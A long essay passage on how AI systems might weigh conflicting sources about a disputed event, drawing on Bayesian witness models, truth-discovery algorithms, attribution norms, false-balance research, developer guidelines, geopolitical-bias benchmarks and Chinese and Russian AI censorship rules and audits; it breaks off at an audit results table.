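So far the ratios have been given without explanation. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model that derives them from how much one trusts a witness. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) describes its basic form. A reliable witness reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers as if by flipping a coin. If r is the probability that the witness is reliable, a report has the likelihood ratio (1 + r)/(1 − r). A report from a witness who is as likely to be reliable as not (r = 0.5) therefore has a ratio of 3, the figure used in the table.

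The report also changes how much to trust the witness. Suppose the claim starts with a 30% chance of being true and each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable. After one report in favour, the claim rises to 56%, but trust in the witness falls to 38%, because a surprising story is more likely to come from an unreliable witness. If a second, independent witness agrees, the claim rises to 79% and trust in the first witness recovers to 53%. A third raises these figures to 92% and 61%. Madsen and colleagues found that people's trust followed this U-shaped path, and that it also fell when people learned that the witnesses shared a background. Sources can be dependent without copying each other. In one of the study's examples, several doctors make their diagnoses separately, but all of them took the same poor course.

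Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a more plausible one. Three strangers who each invent a story will probably not all invent the same odd one.

Outlets can gain people's trust by confirming their beliefs. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modelled this in a 2006 paper on media bias and reputation. In their model, readers cannot check most stories, so they judge an outlet's quality partly by how well its reports fit what they already think. This is reasonable, since a well-informed outlet should agree with a well-founded belief more often than a careless one does. But it gives an outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs, even when it has better information.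 This incentive is weaker when readers soon learn the truth some other way, as they do with weather forecasts and election results.

A report of a factory fire in a closed province needs much more scrutiny than a weather forecast. The exile channel's viewers expect the government to hide deaths, so a low figure might make them trust the channel less. A Western newspaper whose readers think badly of that government faces the same risk. If either reported that the true toll was about eleven, the system should give that report more weight than it would give another report of forty-three. It should likewise give extra weight to a state broadcaster's report when it tells patriotic viewers about a locked exit.

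### An algorithm that looks for copying

Computer scientists call the task of finding true answers among conflicting sources truth discovery. A simple method is to take a majority vote, but this fails when sources copy each other. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents an algorithm that estimates each source's accuracy and detects copying at the same time, without being given the right answers.

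| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
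| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only source A is right throughout. D and E copied from C, and E made a mistake in copying. A majority vote therefore gives the wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy.

The algorithm begins by testing every pair of sources for copying. A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared truth, because a question has many wrong answers and independent sources are unlikely to choose the same one. For a later test on real data, the team assumed that sources err 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. With those settings, each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, each shared truth multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

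In the first round, the algorithm has not yet identified which answers are wrong, so it assigns a high probability of copying within both groups: 0.87 between A and B, and 0.99 between each pair among C, D and E. It then weights each suspected copier's vote by the probability that the source gave its answer independently. "Washington" gets one full vote, about a fifth of a vote and a much smaller fraction, for a total of 1.24. "Google" wins narrowly with 1.30.

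The algorithm then uses this result to retest for copying. A and B now appear to share only correct answers, so the probability of copying between them drops to 0.18 and Google's count rises to 1.85. C, D and E share answers that now look wrong, so copying among them still looks likely. The algorithm has corrected its answers for DeWitt and Halevy, but not for Carey. A and B disagree about him, so their answers get one vote each, while BEA gets 1.25.

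A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy as the average probability of its answers, gives more accurate sources heavier votes, and repeats the cycle. Source A gains weight with every round. In the fourth round its answer for Carey overtakes BEA, and by the eleventh the estimated accuracies are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, compared with true values of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

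Dong and colleagues then tried the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, checking the results for 100 books against the author names on their covers. A majority vote was right for 71% of the books. Accounting for the accuracy of sources alone raised this to 79%, accounting for copying alone to 83%, and accounting for both to 87%. In a simulation where most sources copied, weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a plain majority vote, because the algorithm counted agreement among copiers as evidence of accuracy.

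News from a controlled country is harder to assess than bookstore listings. The method assumes that an independent source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one, which fails when every editor must print the same official lie. It also deals with facts that don't change, while a death toll changes by the hour. Reports of a single fire contain too few facts to show which outlets copy which, so the system would have to compare the outlets over many earlier stories.

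The results were more worrying when the team added deliberate liars to a simulated set of 25 sources. Even a thousand liars could not falsify one fact if they all copied a ringleader's entries exactly. But four were enough when the ringleader told the truth about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its entries. A state broadcaster that reports football and road openings correctly but misreports one fire behaves much like that ringleader. Falsifying five facts at once took more than 700 such liars, so the method is better at catching frequent lies than an occasional important one.

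Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, studied the same problem in AI agents, many of them variants of the same underlying model. She found that looking for shared errors becomes circular when the copying group is the majority, because the group's answers win the vote and look correct, so its members appear to share no errors. She proposes discounting sources by their known origin, or by how often they agree, whether right or wrong, so that a group counts as about one vote. Where authorities control the media, an AI system could use ownership in the same way, treating all outlets under one propaganda department as a single source on politically sensitive matters.

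This remedy can also reduce accuracy. On 160 exam questions, Berti-Equille's method raised accuracy from 62% to 72%. But across 2,852 combinations of agents, discounting a group helped when the group was weaker than the others and hurt when it was the strongest, and she found no way to tell which was the case without knowing some correct answers. With 20 known answers, choosing the single best agent beat every method of combining the agents' answers on three of the four tests. Exam questions are very different from news, but the lesson probably carries over. A system may learn more about its sources from a few past disasters for which a court or later inquiry established the toll than from even a sophisticated voting method. Goldman likewise thinks that track records may be the best evidence a layperson can have, because anyone can check a prediction once the facts are known.

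### Guessed probabilities and hidden copies

Critics can fairly ask where the figures in the table would come from, since nobody has counted how often officials in a given province admit to deaths that did not happen. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models weigh sources, acknowledges that although Drugs.com is more credible on drugs than on films, data on reliability by source and type of claim does not exist at scale.

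Rough figures are enough for some conclusions. If false admissions were twice as common as the table supposes, the admission's ratio would be 10 and the claim's probability would still reach 91%. The denial remains weak evidence as long as the government denies nearly everything. Any other method also relies on such guesses. A system that always believes the highest-rated outlet assumes, without stating it, that the outlet's reports have a high ratio on every subject.

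The guesses matter far more when the system multiplies them. Five independent reports with a ratio of 3 give 243 to 1, but with a ratio of 1.5 they give less than 8 to 1. The highest totals are therefore the most sensitive to the guesses, and a system that told a user "99.6%" would mislead them. It should try a range of values and assert only what holds across the range.

Copying raises a similar problem because it is often hidden, but the system can still allow for it. Take the five reports again, and suppose there is a 10% chance, whether or not the claim is true, that all of them came from one script. The ratio then falls from 243 to about 6. Even a 1% chance brings it down to about 36. So after the first two or three reports, it is usually more useful to find out whether the sources are separate than to find more of them.

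This caution will sometimes be unfair. Five exile reporters may each speak to a different family and write similar stories because similar things happened, but a cautious system would give the five reports little more credit than one. Reporters can reduce this risk by describing how they got the story, as far as their sources' safety allows.

### Motives and the starting odds

Any source can have a motive. The ministry wants a low figure, the exile channel may want a high one, and the wire service wants to keep its accreditation. Goldman concedes that both sides of a dispute often have compromising interests. He also cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs to show that interests can have measurable effects. In that study, 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports sponsored by drug companies.

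A critic using the likelihood ratio can't discount the exile channel's report just by calling the channel hostile to the government. The critic also has to say how often the channel would report forty-three deaths if only eleven people had died. If its hostility would lead it to report forty-three regardless, the ratio is 1 and the report supports neither figure. Developers can also test a system for one-sided suspicion by swapping the countries' names in a story and checking whether it treats a ministry in a Western capital as it treats one in Asia. If the answers differ, there should be a difference in the two ministries' records that justifies it.

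The starting odds are a harder problem. An AI model that learned about a country mostly from its state agency may have read of hundreds of fires with few deaths, and so start at 9 to 1 against a toll above thirty. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, those odds also affect how reliable each source looks. If a witness starts with a 50% chance of being reliable, that chance falls to 17% if they report the high toll and rises to 64% if they report the low one. The controlled press's past coverage therefore makes its new reports look more trustworthy.

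Western coverage can shift a model's starting odds the other way. A model trained mostly on stories about cover-ups in that country might start at 9 to 1 in favour of the high toll. If this model and one that started at 1 to 9 both gave a report from the exile channel a likelihood ratio of 3, the first would put the probability of the high toll at 96% and the second at 25%.

Strong evidence can overcome a bad starting estimate, and five independent reports would bring even the sceptical model to 96%, but a closed province seldom produces that many. A developer could instead have the system start from even odds, or from the tolls of comparable fires in countries where courts and reporters could count the dead freely. Choosing comparable fires takes judgment too, since a country that locks up reporters may also neglect its fire inspections. The system can at least keep its starting estimate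 separate from the strength of the evidence, and tell the user that the exile report roughly triples the odds of a high toll, whatever the user believed before.

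## The case for reporting who says what

If a system tells users how far a report should move the odds, users decide only the starting odds. People who favour attribution want users to decide both. They want the system to name who gives each death toll for the factory fire, describe how that source could know, and stop there. They argue that a system with users on every side of a dispute should work like a wire service rather than a judge.

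### Why leave the verdict to the reader

An attributed statement is hard to get wrong. If an emergency office counts eleven dead by the morning after a fire and a court later finds that thirty-eight people died, it is still true that the office counted eleven, but false that only eleven people died. That morning, an AI system can check what the office reported but not how many people died. Its guess about the actual death toll depends partly on whose newspapers are most common in its training text.

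Errors also spread differently when millions of people use one system. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people its verdict on each disputed event and is right 80% of the time. It would mislead all of them about one event in five and none of them about the rest, which averages 200,000 people per event. If a thousand newspapers with a thousand readers each decided separately and were also right 80% of the time, the average would be the same. But the newspapers would mislead close to 200,000 people every time, and those readers could pick up another paper that disagreed.

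*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, similarly warns that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". It suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and choose its answer as a policy for all of them.

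Reporting who says what is also more legitimate, because nobody elected a company in California or Hangzhou to rule on what happened in someone else's province. Governments also pressure these companies. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". A company whose model only reports who says what gives officials less to object to. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before that order, which is some evidence that even-handedness is not just a way of keeping customers.

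I think the scale argument is the strongest of these when a question is unresolved. It is much weaker once there is good evidence, because withholding a well-supported answer from a million people also repeats an error a million times.

### How news agencies and Wikipedia attribute

An agency reporter writes in her own voice about what she saw and gives a source for what she didn't see. If she stood in front of the factory, she can write that the roof had collapsed without citing anyone, but she needs a source for the death toll. When a source is anonymous, the Associated Press also requires the story to explain why the source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, what motive the source had for talking.

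The choice of verb can bias an attribution. In the wire report on the fire, officials "have confirmed" eleven deaths while residents "speak of" many more, which makes the official figure sound established and the residents' account sound like rumour. Wikipedia's style manual recommends "said" because "revealed" implies that a statement is true and "claimed" suggests that it isn't. An AI system that writes "Beijing claims" and "Washington says" takes Washington's side through its choice of verbs alone.

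Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should name who holds a contested view in the sentence that states it. They should state uncontested facts from reliable sources plainly, because attributing a fact to someone in the text makes it look like an opinion. They should also give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

That last rule means attribution can't replace ratings. Somebody has to decide which sources are reliable before anyone can say what is prominent in them, and the article will rarely include the version of an outlet that editors have deprecated. An AI system has the same problem. Twenty pages may mention the fire when the answer has room for only three or four sources, and choosing them involves judging whom to believe.

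### What developers tell their models

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which says the Spec rests on five values. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, and two bear on disputed news: "Be honest and transparent" and "Facilitate human agency". The Spec warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

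That warning is about people's wishes and society's choices. It is a good reason not to tell users which country should own an island, but it hardly applies to the question of how many people died in a fire.

An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from February 2025, dealt with evidence more directly. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reviews its rule on taking an objective point of view, which asked the model to attribute opinions, give each view attention in proportion to its support and evidence, and point out claims that contradict well-established evidence. So even then OpenAI was not asking for equal time. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the one before it.

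Anthropic's constitution gives reasons both for and against attribution. In favour, it asks Claude to offer "balanced perspectives where relevant" and to respect users' right to reach their own conclusions. But balance on controversial topics is only a default, and a company that builds a debate-practice app on Claude can switch it off.

Some of Claude's guidelines favour giving a verdict. Claude's confidence should follow the evidence even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This rule names no country, so it applies to a health ministry in Washington as much as to an emergency office in a closed province. The guidelines also count "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy" as epistemic cowardice, which is a breach of honesty. They forbid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective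 emphasis. If Claude had good grounds for thinking that a death toll was several times higher than the official figure, it would break this rule by saying only that "officials have counted eleven dead", even if they had.

The constitution does not specify which disputes Claude should cover with balance and which it should judge, because Anthropic generally prefers training judgment to setting fixed rules. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a campaign group that accuses Claude of left-wing bias, complains that Claude is told to apply "appropriate skepticism" to unreliable websites but that the document barely explains how Claude identifies them. The group has a political aim, but its complaint is reasonable. For example, the phrase doesn't make clear whether a state broadcaster counts as unreliable if its reports are accurate on football but false on fires.

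Outsiders can at least read the rules and argue about them. Anthropic released its constitution for anyone to use. OpenAI did the same with the February 2025 Spec and published the prompts it used to test how well models follow it.

### Territorial disputes as a test

People on opposite sides of a border dispute often ask the same question in different languages, so these disputes are a convenient test. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a benchmark built from a Wikipedia list of 251 disputed territories. Each multiple-choice question, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or of Morocco, appears in English and in each claimant's language, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages. For the 161 territories that the list shows under one country's control, the researchers checked how often a model named that country.

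| Instruction to GPT-4 | Named the controlling country when asked in its language | Named it when asked in other claimants' languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely country | 76.9% | 63.2% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% |
| Answer as a citizen of a country that speaks the question's language | 80.6% | 60.3% |

The gap between the two columns is what the team calls geopolitical bias. The peacekeeper instruction halved it and the citizen instruction widened it.

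All three instructions made GPT-4 pick a country, so the table shows how a system answers when it has to give a verdict. GPT-4 often reported who says what anyway. When the team asked about Crimea in Russian, it answered "Russia" but noted that Ukraine's claim is internationally recognized. In Ukrainian, it answered "Ukraine" and added that the annexation was illegal. The added notes are fairly compatible, although the verdicts conflict.

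Telling a model to be neutral did not reliably fix the problem. Told to act as a peacekeeper, GPT-4 answered "Ukraine" in both languages. But on the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian, it answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic under the plain instruction, and as a peacekeeper it still answered "Israel" in Hebrew but switched to "Syria" in Arabic.

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of retrieval with a follow-up benchmark, BordIRLines, which gave models ten Wikipedia passages with each of 720 questions on the same territories. Bias here is the gap between the two columns above as a percentage of the second. For Cohere's Command-R, it fell from 28.7% with no passages to 12.2% with passages in the user's own language, and to 5.9% with passages in all the relevant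 languages. GPT-4o's answers became slightly less consistent across languages when it was given passages only in the user's language, with agreement dropping from 79.9% without passages to 77.2%.

This is decent support for showing a model what each side writes, but it also reveals two obstacles to attribution. When the question was in English, about 94% of the retrieved passages were English too, even though the search covered every claimant's language, so a list of who says what would leave out most of the claimants for an English-speaking user. GPT-4o was also given the same neutral English passage on the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, and answered "Vietnam" in Vietnamese and "PRC" in Chinese, citing different parts of the evidence each time, so a model could attribute every sentence accurately and still choose the ones that suit its reader.

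Those models are old, but newer ones still vary with the language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models with ten prompts about Taiwan's status in English and Traditional Chinese, and 15 of them took inconsistent stances. Only GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 had perfect scores in both languages. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both, so a model can be steady across languages and still fail. The scores also depend on an answer key that Beijing would not accept.

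The updated results of *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) cover China's claims in the South China Sea. All eleven models, whether American, Chinese or European, leaned further towards Beijing in Chinese than in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 1.27 in English, on the American side of the scale, and 0.05 in Chinese, close to the middle. ByteDance's seed-2.0-lite gave neutral answers 79% of the time, while five of the other models never did.

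On Russia and Ukraine, language seems to matter less than the models' overall lean. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged models' scores over the languages of 197 countries and territories, with negative numbers favouring Ukraine. The mean was about −48 and the standard deviation under 5, though Ukraine scored about −70. The average can't show whether this lean is bias or a fair reading of the evidence, because that depends on what the questions were about.

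### Names, sovereignty and events

Russian and Ukrainian state media disagree about Crimea on several separate points. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, includes a comparison of their coverage by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not see the country labels. The Russian outlets reported 96–97% support for "reunification" in the 2014 referendum and referred to Sergei Aksyonov, the peninsula's Russian-backed leader, by his official title. The Ukrainian outlets called him the head of a "puppet government".

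"Reunification" and "puppet government" are names that carry a judgment, and no investigation will establish which is correct. A system can report both, say who uses them, and use plainer words in its own writing.

Attribution also suits sovereignty, which is a claim of right, but some of the related facts are undisputed. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, and most governments regard it as Ukrainian. BorderLines allows only one answer to cover both facts, which may explain part of the inconsistency it found. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reproduces a better kind of answer, given when a model was asked whether Taiwan belongs to China. The model stated as fact that Taiwan has its own government, military and economy, then attributed the claim of ownership to Beijing. DeepSeek, given the same question, replied that it wasn't sure how to approach it and offered to chat about maths instead.

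The 96–97% figure is a factual claim about what share of voters backed the proposal. The system should weigh the evidence for it as it would for any other report, for example by asking who counted the ballots and who was free to campaign against the proposal. It should treat a death toll the same way.

Models already seem to treat some of these disputes differently. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) compared Korean, Japanese, Chinese and US models. On the ownership of Dokdo, islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, the Korean model's answers favored Korea and the Japanese model's were split. On the "comfort women", whom Japan's wartime military forced into sexual slavery, the Chinese and US models' answers also favored Korea. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the models' training texts overlap and China has its own grievance.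 But survivors' testimony and wartime documents can settle much of what happened to these women, unlike the question of who ought to own an islet.

### When balance misleads

False balance means presenting a settled fact as one opinion among several. Experiments on news articles suggest that it harms readers' understanding. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned people to read different articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read claims both for and against a link were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that medical experts were divided. Readers can come away from such an article with a false belief even if it attributes every claim correctly.

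Telling readers how the evidence divides may not fix this. In Koehler (2016), *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, participants saw how many experts on a panel agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. The comments made it harder for people to tell issues on which experts largely agreed from issues on which they were split, even with the counts in front of them. This is discouraging for AI systems, because a quotation from each side is the easiest thing for a retrieval system to supply.

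These experiments concerned expert opinion, not reports from a closed province, and the participants read articles instead of questioning a chatbot. Users can ask a chatbot which side has the better evidence. I doubt that many do, and a system that always declines to answer would not help those who do.

Defenders of attribution reply that the fault lies in naming sources without describing them. A fuller version of the answer about the factory might read: "The provincial emergency office, which controls the site and is responsible for fire safety, has counted eleven bodies. An exile channel that opposes the government and cannot enter the country reports forty-three deaths, citing a hospital worker and two relatives of the missing. No outside reporter has reached the factory." This version describes each source's access and interests, so a reader can see why the official figure is better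 evidence that at least eleven people died than that only eleven did.

I find this reply convincing for the first morning because it is short and accurate, and almost no later discovery would make it wrong. Writing it takes judgment, since somebody has to decide which details are relevant, such as responsibility for fire safety, but naming a death toll would take more.

The reply works less well as time passes. If the system attributes every disputed claim, a government can make it present any fact as an opinion by denying it, and a government that controls its press can get that denial into fifty papers by evening. As the likelihood ratios showed, a routine denial is almost no evidence. So the system needs to base its decision to withhold a verdict on the strength of the evidence, not on whether anyone objects. Once an independent court has examined the bodies and the payroll and found that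 thirty-eight people died, the system should answer thirty-eight, credit the court, and mention that the ministry still gives the figure as eleven.

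## The case for following local sources and local law

People who want an AI system to answer "eleven" about the factory fire usually give one of two reasons. Some say that the people of a country know best what happens there. Others say that its government has the right to decide what a service may tell the public on its territory. Officials often give both reasons, but only the first is a reason to think that eleven is the true figure. The second would apply even if the figure were false.

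### What local people know

Someone who worked in the factory may know that the night shift included people not on the payroll, some of whom slept on the third floor. A foreign reporter who arrives the next day might not think to ask and may not speak the language. Edward Said, a Palestinian-American scholar, complained in *Covering Islam* (1981) that foreign reporters covering the hostage crisis in Tehran generally knew no Persian.

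Foreign news also reflects foreign interests. In 1979 Mustapha Masmoudi, who had run the Tunisian government's information policy, wrote that the big international agencies supplied almost 80% of the world's news. He estimated that they gave only 20 to 30% of their coverage to developing countries, where nearly three-quarters of the world's people lived.

The political scientist Lance Bennett found that a newspaper's coverage can also follow its own government. In a 1990 article, he compared *The New York Times*' coverage of US aid to Nicaragua's rebels with the debate in Congress. Critical opinions appeared while Congress was fighting over the aid and faded when opposition there collapsed, although polls showed that most Americans still opposed the aid. Bennett called this "indexing". Later research on US conflict with Libya found exceptions, because reporters also took criticism from foreign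 officials. But a model trained mainly on American newspaper coverage of a distant war could treat the range of opinion in Washington as the whole range.

Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) that ownership, advertising, reliance on official sources, organised complaints and anticommunism filter American news without a censor. In their best-known comparison, leading US media gave more coverage to the murder of one priest in communist Poland than to the murders of a hundred church figures in Latin American states friendly to Washington. This is evidence of uneven attention rather than inaccuracy, since the priest really had been murdered. But uneven attention still limits what an AI system can learn from those media.

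In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give them too little credibility. One of her examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that refuses to believe a black defendant. An AI system that learned to discount garment workers because they are poor or write in a minority language would repeat that injustice in every conversation about the fire. Fricker argues that hearers should notice their likely prejudice and give the speaker more credibility to compensate.

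Ukrainians have made a similar complaint about Western chatbots. In *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi described several that treated responsibility for the war as a matter of perspective. He wrote that for Ukrainians, watching these systems hesitate over basic facts was "its own form of betrayal".

### Why a state may set the rules

China's government asserted in a 2010 white paper that "the Internet sovereignty of China should be respected and protected." On this view, a chatbot should follow local law, as a foreign bank does even when its managers think the law is foolish. Democracies make similar demands. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial and expects online services to comply. A company that obeys speech law in Germany therefore needs a reason for refusing to do so in China. The best reason is probably that German voters, courts and newspapers can challenge the law, but that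 is an objection to how China makes its rules, not to states regulating speech.

Russian officials emphasise values and security. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that AI models must fully match Russia's laws and traditional values, and that "it was important for us to give Russian AI its own color" (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values”* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) traces this thinking to Russian military publications, which it says have treated the formation of values as a security battlefield since at least 2014. People on the other side of the war share some of this worry. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) also describes chatbots as a means of attacking how people think, and calls on European governments to fund continuous audits of them.

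Following local law may also keep a foreign AI system available. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and users who lose a foreign system lose its help with a diagnosis, a lease or a child's homework as well as its account of a fire. Samokhodskyi argues that when Western companies stay out of markets such as Belarus, they leave those markets to Russia's Yandex and China's DeepSeek. He is criticising Western restrictions, not recommending that companies obey Belarusian censors. But a company that wants to comply and stay can use the same reasoning, and it has a decent case if only a few subjects are off limits.

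### The rules in late 2026

China has no single AI law. Its core rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the articles that affect chatbots' answers. Article 4 requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The regulator counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024.

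A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 gives developers more detail. China's standards on generative AI include guidance on answering questions about the country's political system and history, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated them. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET doubts that China can fully enforce the stricter parts, because its AI companies compete hard and release models quickly.

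The regulator does check, though. During a campaign in 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. This year's campaign has removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), an article in People's Daily, which is state media. The article lists targets such as fabricated news, impersonation and harm to minors. Many other governments would also want to stop these, but the authorities running the campaign also decide which news is fabricated.

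Russia's first comprehensive AI law took effect on 1 September 2026. It covers models with at least one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, describe it as a bargain in which developers can get state support and perhaps protected markets if their models qualify as "sovereign" or "national". To qualify, a developer must be a Russian company and must generate and store answers in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. The model must also pass a check that it conforms to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

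The government had not adopted a procedure for that assessment when Kuteynikov and Popovets wrote in October. The digital ministry is drafting one with the FSB, Russia's security service. Under a draft described by the newspaper *Vedomosti*, accredited laboratories would question each model and try to bypass its safeguards, and the ministry would then decide.

The law does not ban foreign models. The law firm Denuo (2026) reported that lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's ban on cross-border AI. Grigorenko said in June that the government was not considering any such ban, according to Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026). But the government may name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Kuteynikov and Popovets add that the law may apply to foreign developers who serve users in Russia.

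Russia's AI law does not list forbidden questions, but the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* argues that it may still make developers censor in advance. Russian law already restricts what people may say about the war in Ukraine, so a developer who wants the new status under the AI law has reason to refuse more than the law requires, or to adopt the government's terms. In April, a deputy minister whose department drafted the AI law said AI should have censorship mechanisms for both questions and answers.

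The closest Western counterpart is the European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik, two Russian state media outlets. In March 2022 the EU prohibited companies from broadcasting the outlets' content or helping to distribute it, including online. RT's French branch challenged the ban and lost at the EU's General Court that July. The regulation is older than ChatGPT, so it is arguable whether a chatbot that summarises an RT article is distributing RT's content.

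The EU ban limits what people in Europe can read and makes it harder to report who says what. But it restricts named outlets without dictating what an AI system says about the war, so a chatbot in Paris can still report the Kremlin's position and quote its critics. China's rules apply to the answer itself, as will Russia's test for favoured models. A company that obeys the EU ban can't claim that law should never influence an answer, but it can reasonably object more strongly to a law that dictates the answer.

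### What models developed under these rules say

Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

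The Chinese models also gave more answers that missed every key fact. DeepSeek did so about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models in this part of the test. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. That may have been an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about him, but censorship of the training text would make such an error more likely. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

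Pan and Xu also looked for explanations other than regulation. Switching to English made some difference, but much less than where the model came from. If censored training text were the whole cause, the switch should have removed most of the gap. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, where the Chinese models should also have done badly if they were simply worse. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its openness. This is good evidence that the companies restrict answers deliberately, but the study is observational and does not prove that the law caused them to do so. Pan and Xu disclose that they own shares in American technology companies.

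US government tests point the same way. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. But the department promotes American AI, so it has an obvious interest in this result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Pan and Xu's agreement is therefore stronger evidence than a second test from the same department would be. The rates were also modest on one dataset, where DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

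Tests have produced different results on whether Chinese AI systems answer differently depending on the language of the prompt. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how Reporters Without Borders put over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and found almost identical censorship in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The two groups tested different systems with different questions, and a chatbot may have filters that the underlying model lacks. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. CAISI's evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered capability and cost but did not include a censorship score.

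### The Policy Genome audit

Ihor Samokhodskyi's project, Policy Genome, published an audit in January 2026 of how chatbots describe Russia's war in Ukraine. The project asked six chatbots seven questions each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions included who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the massacre at Bucha and whether it hosted secret American bioweapons laboratories. Two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to the Lithuanian site Res Publica.

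| System | Asked in Russian | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (Yandex) | Endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 6 of 7 answers | Refused 6 of 7 questions |
| DeepSeek | Endorsed it in 2 of 7 | Accurate |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | Never endorsed it | Never endorsed it |

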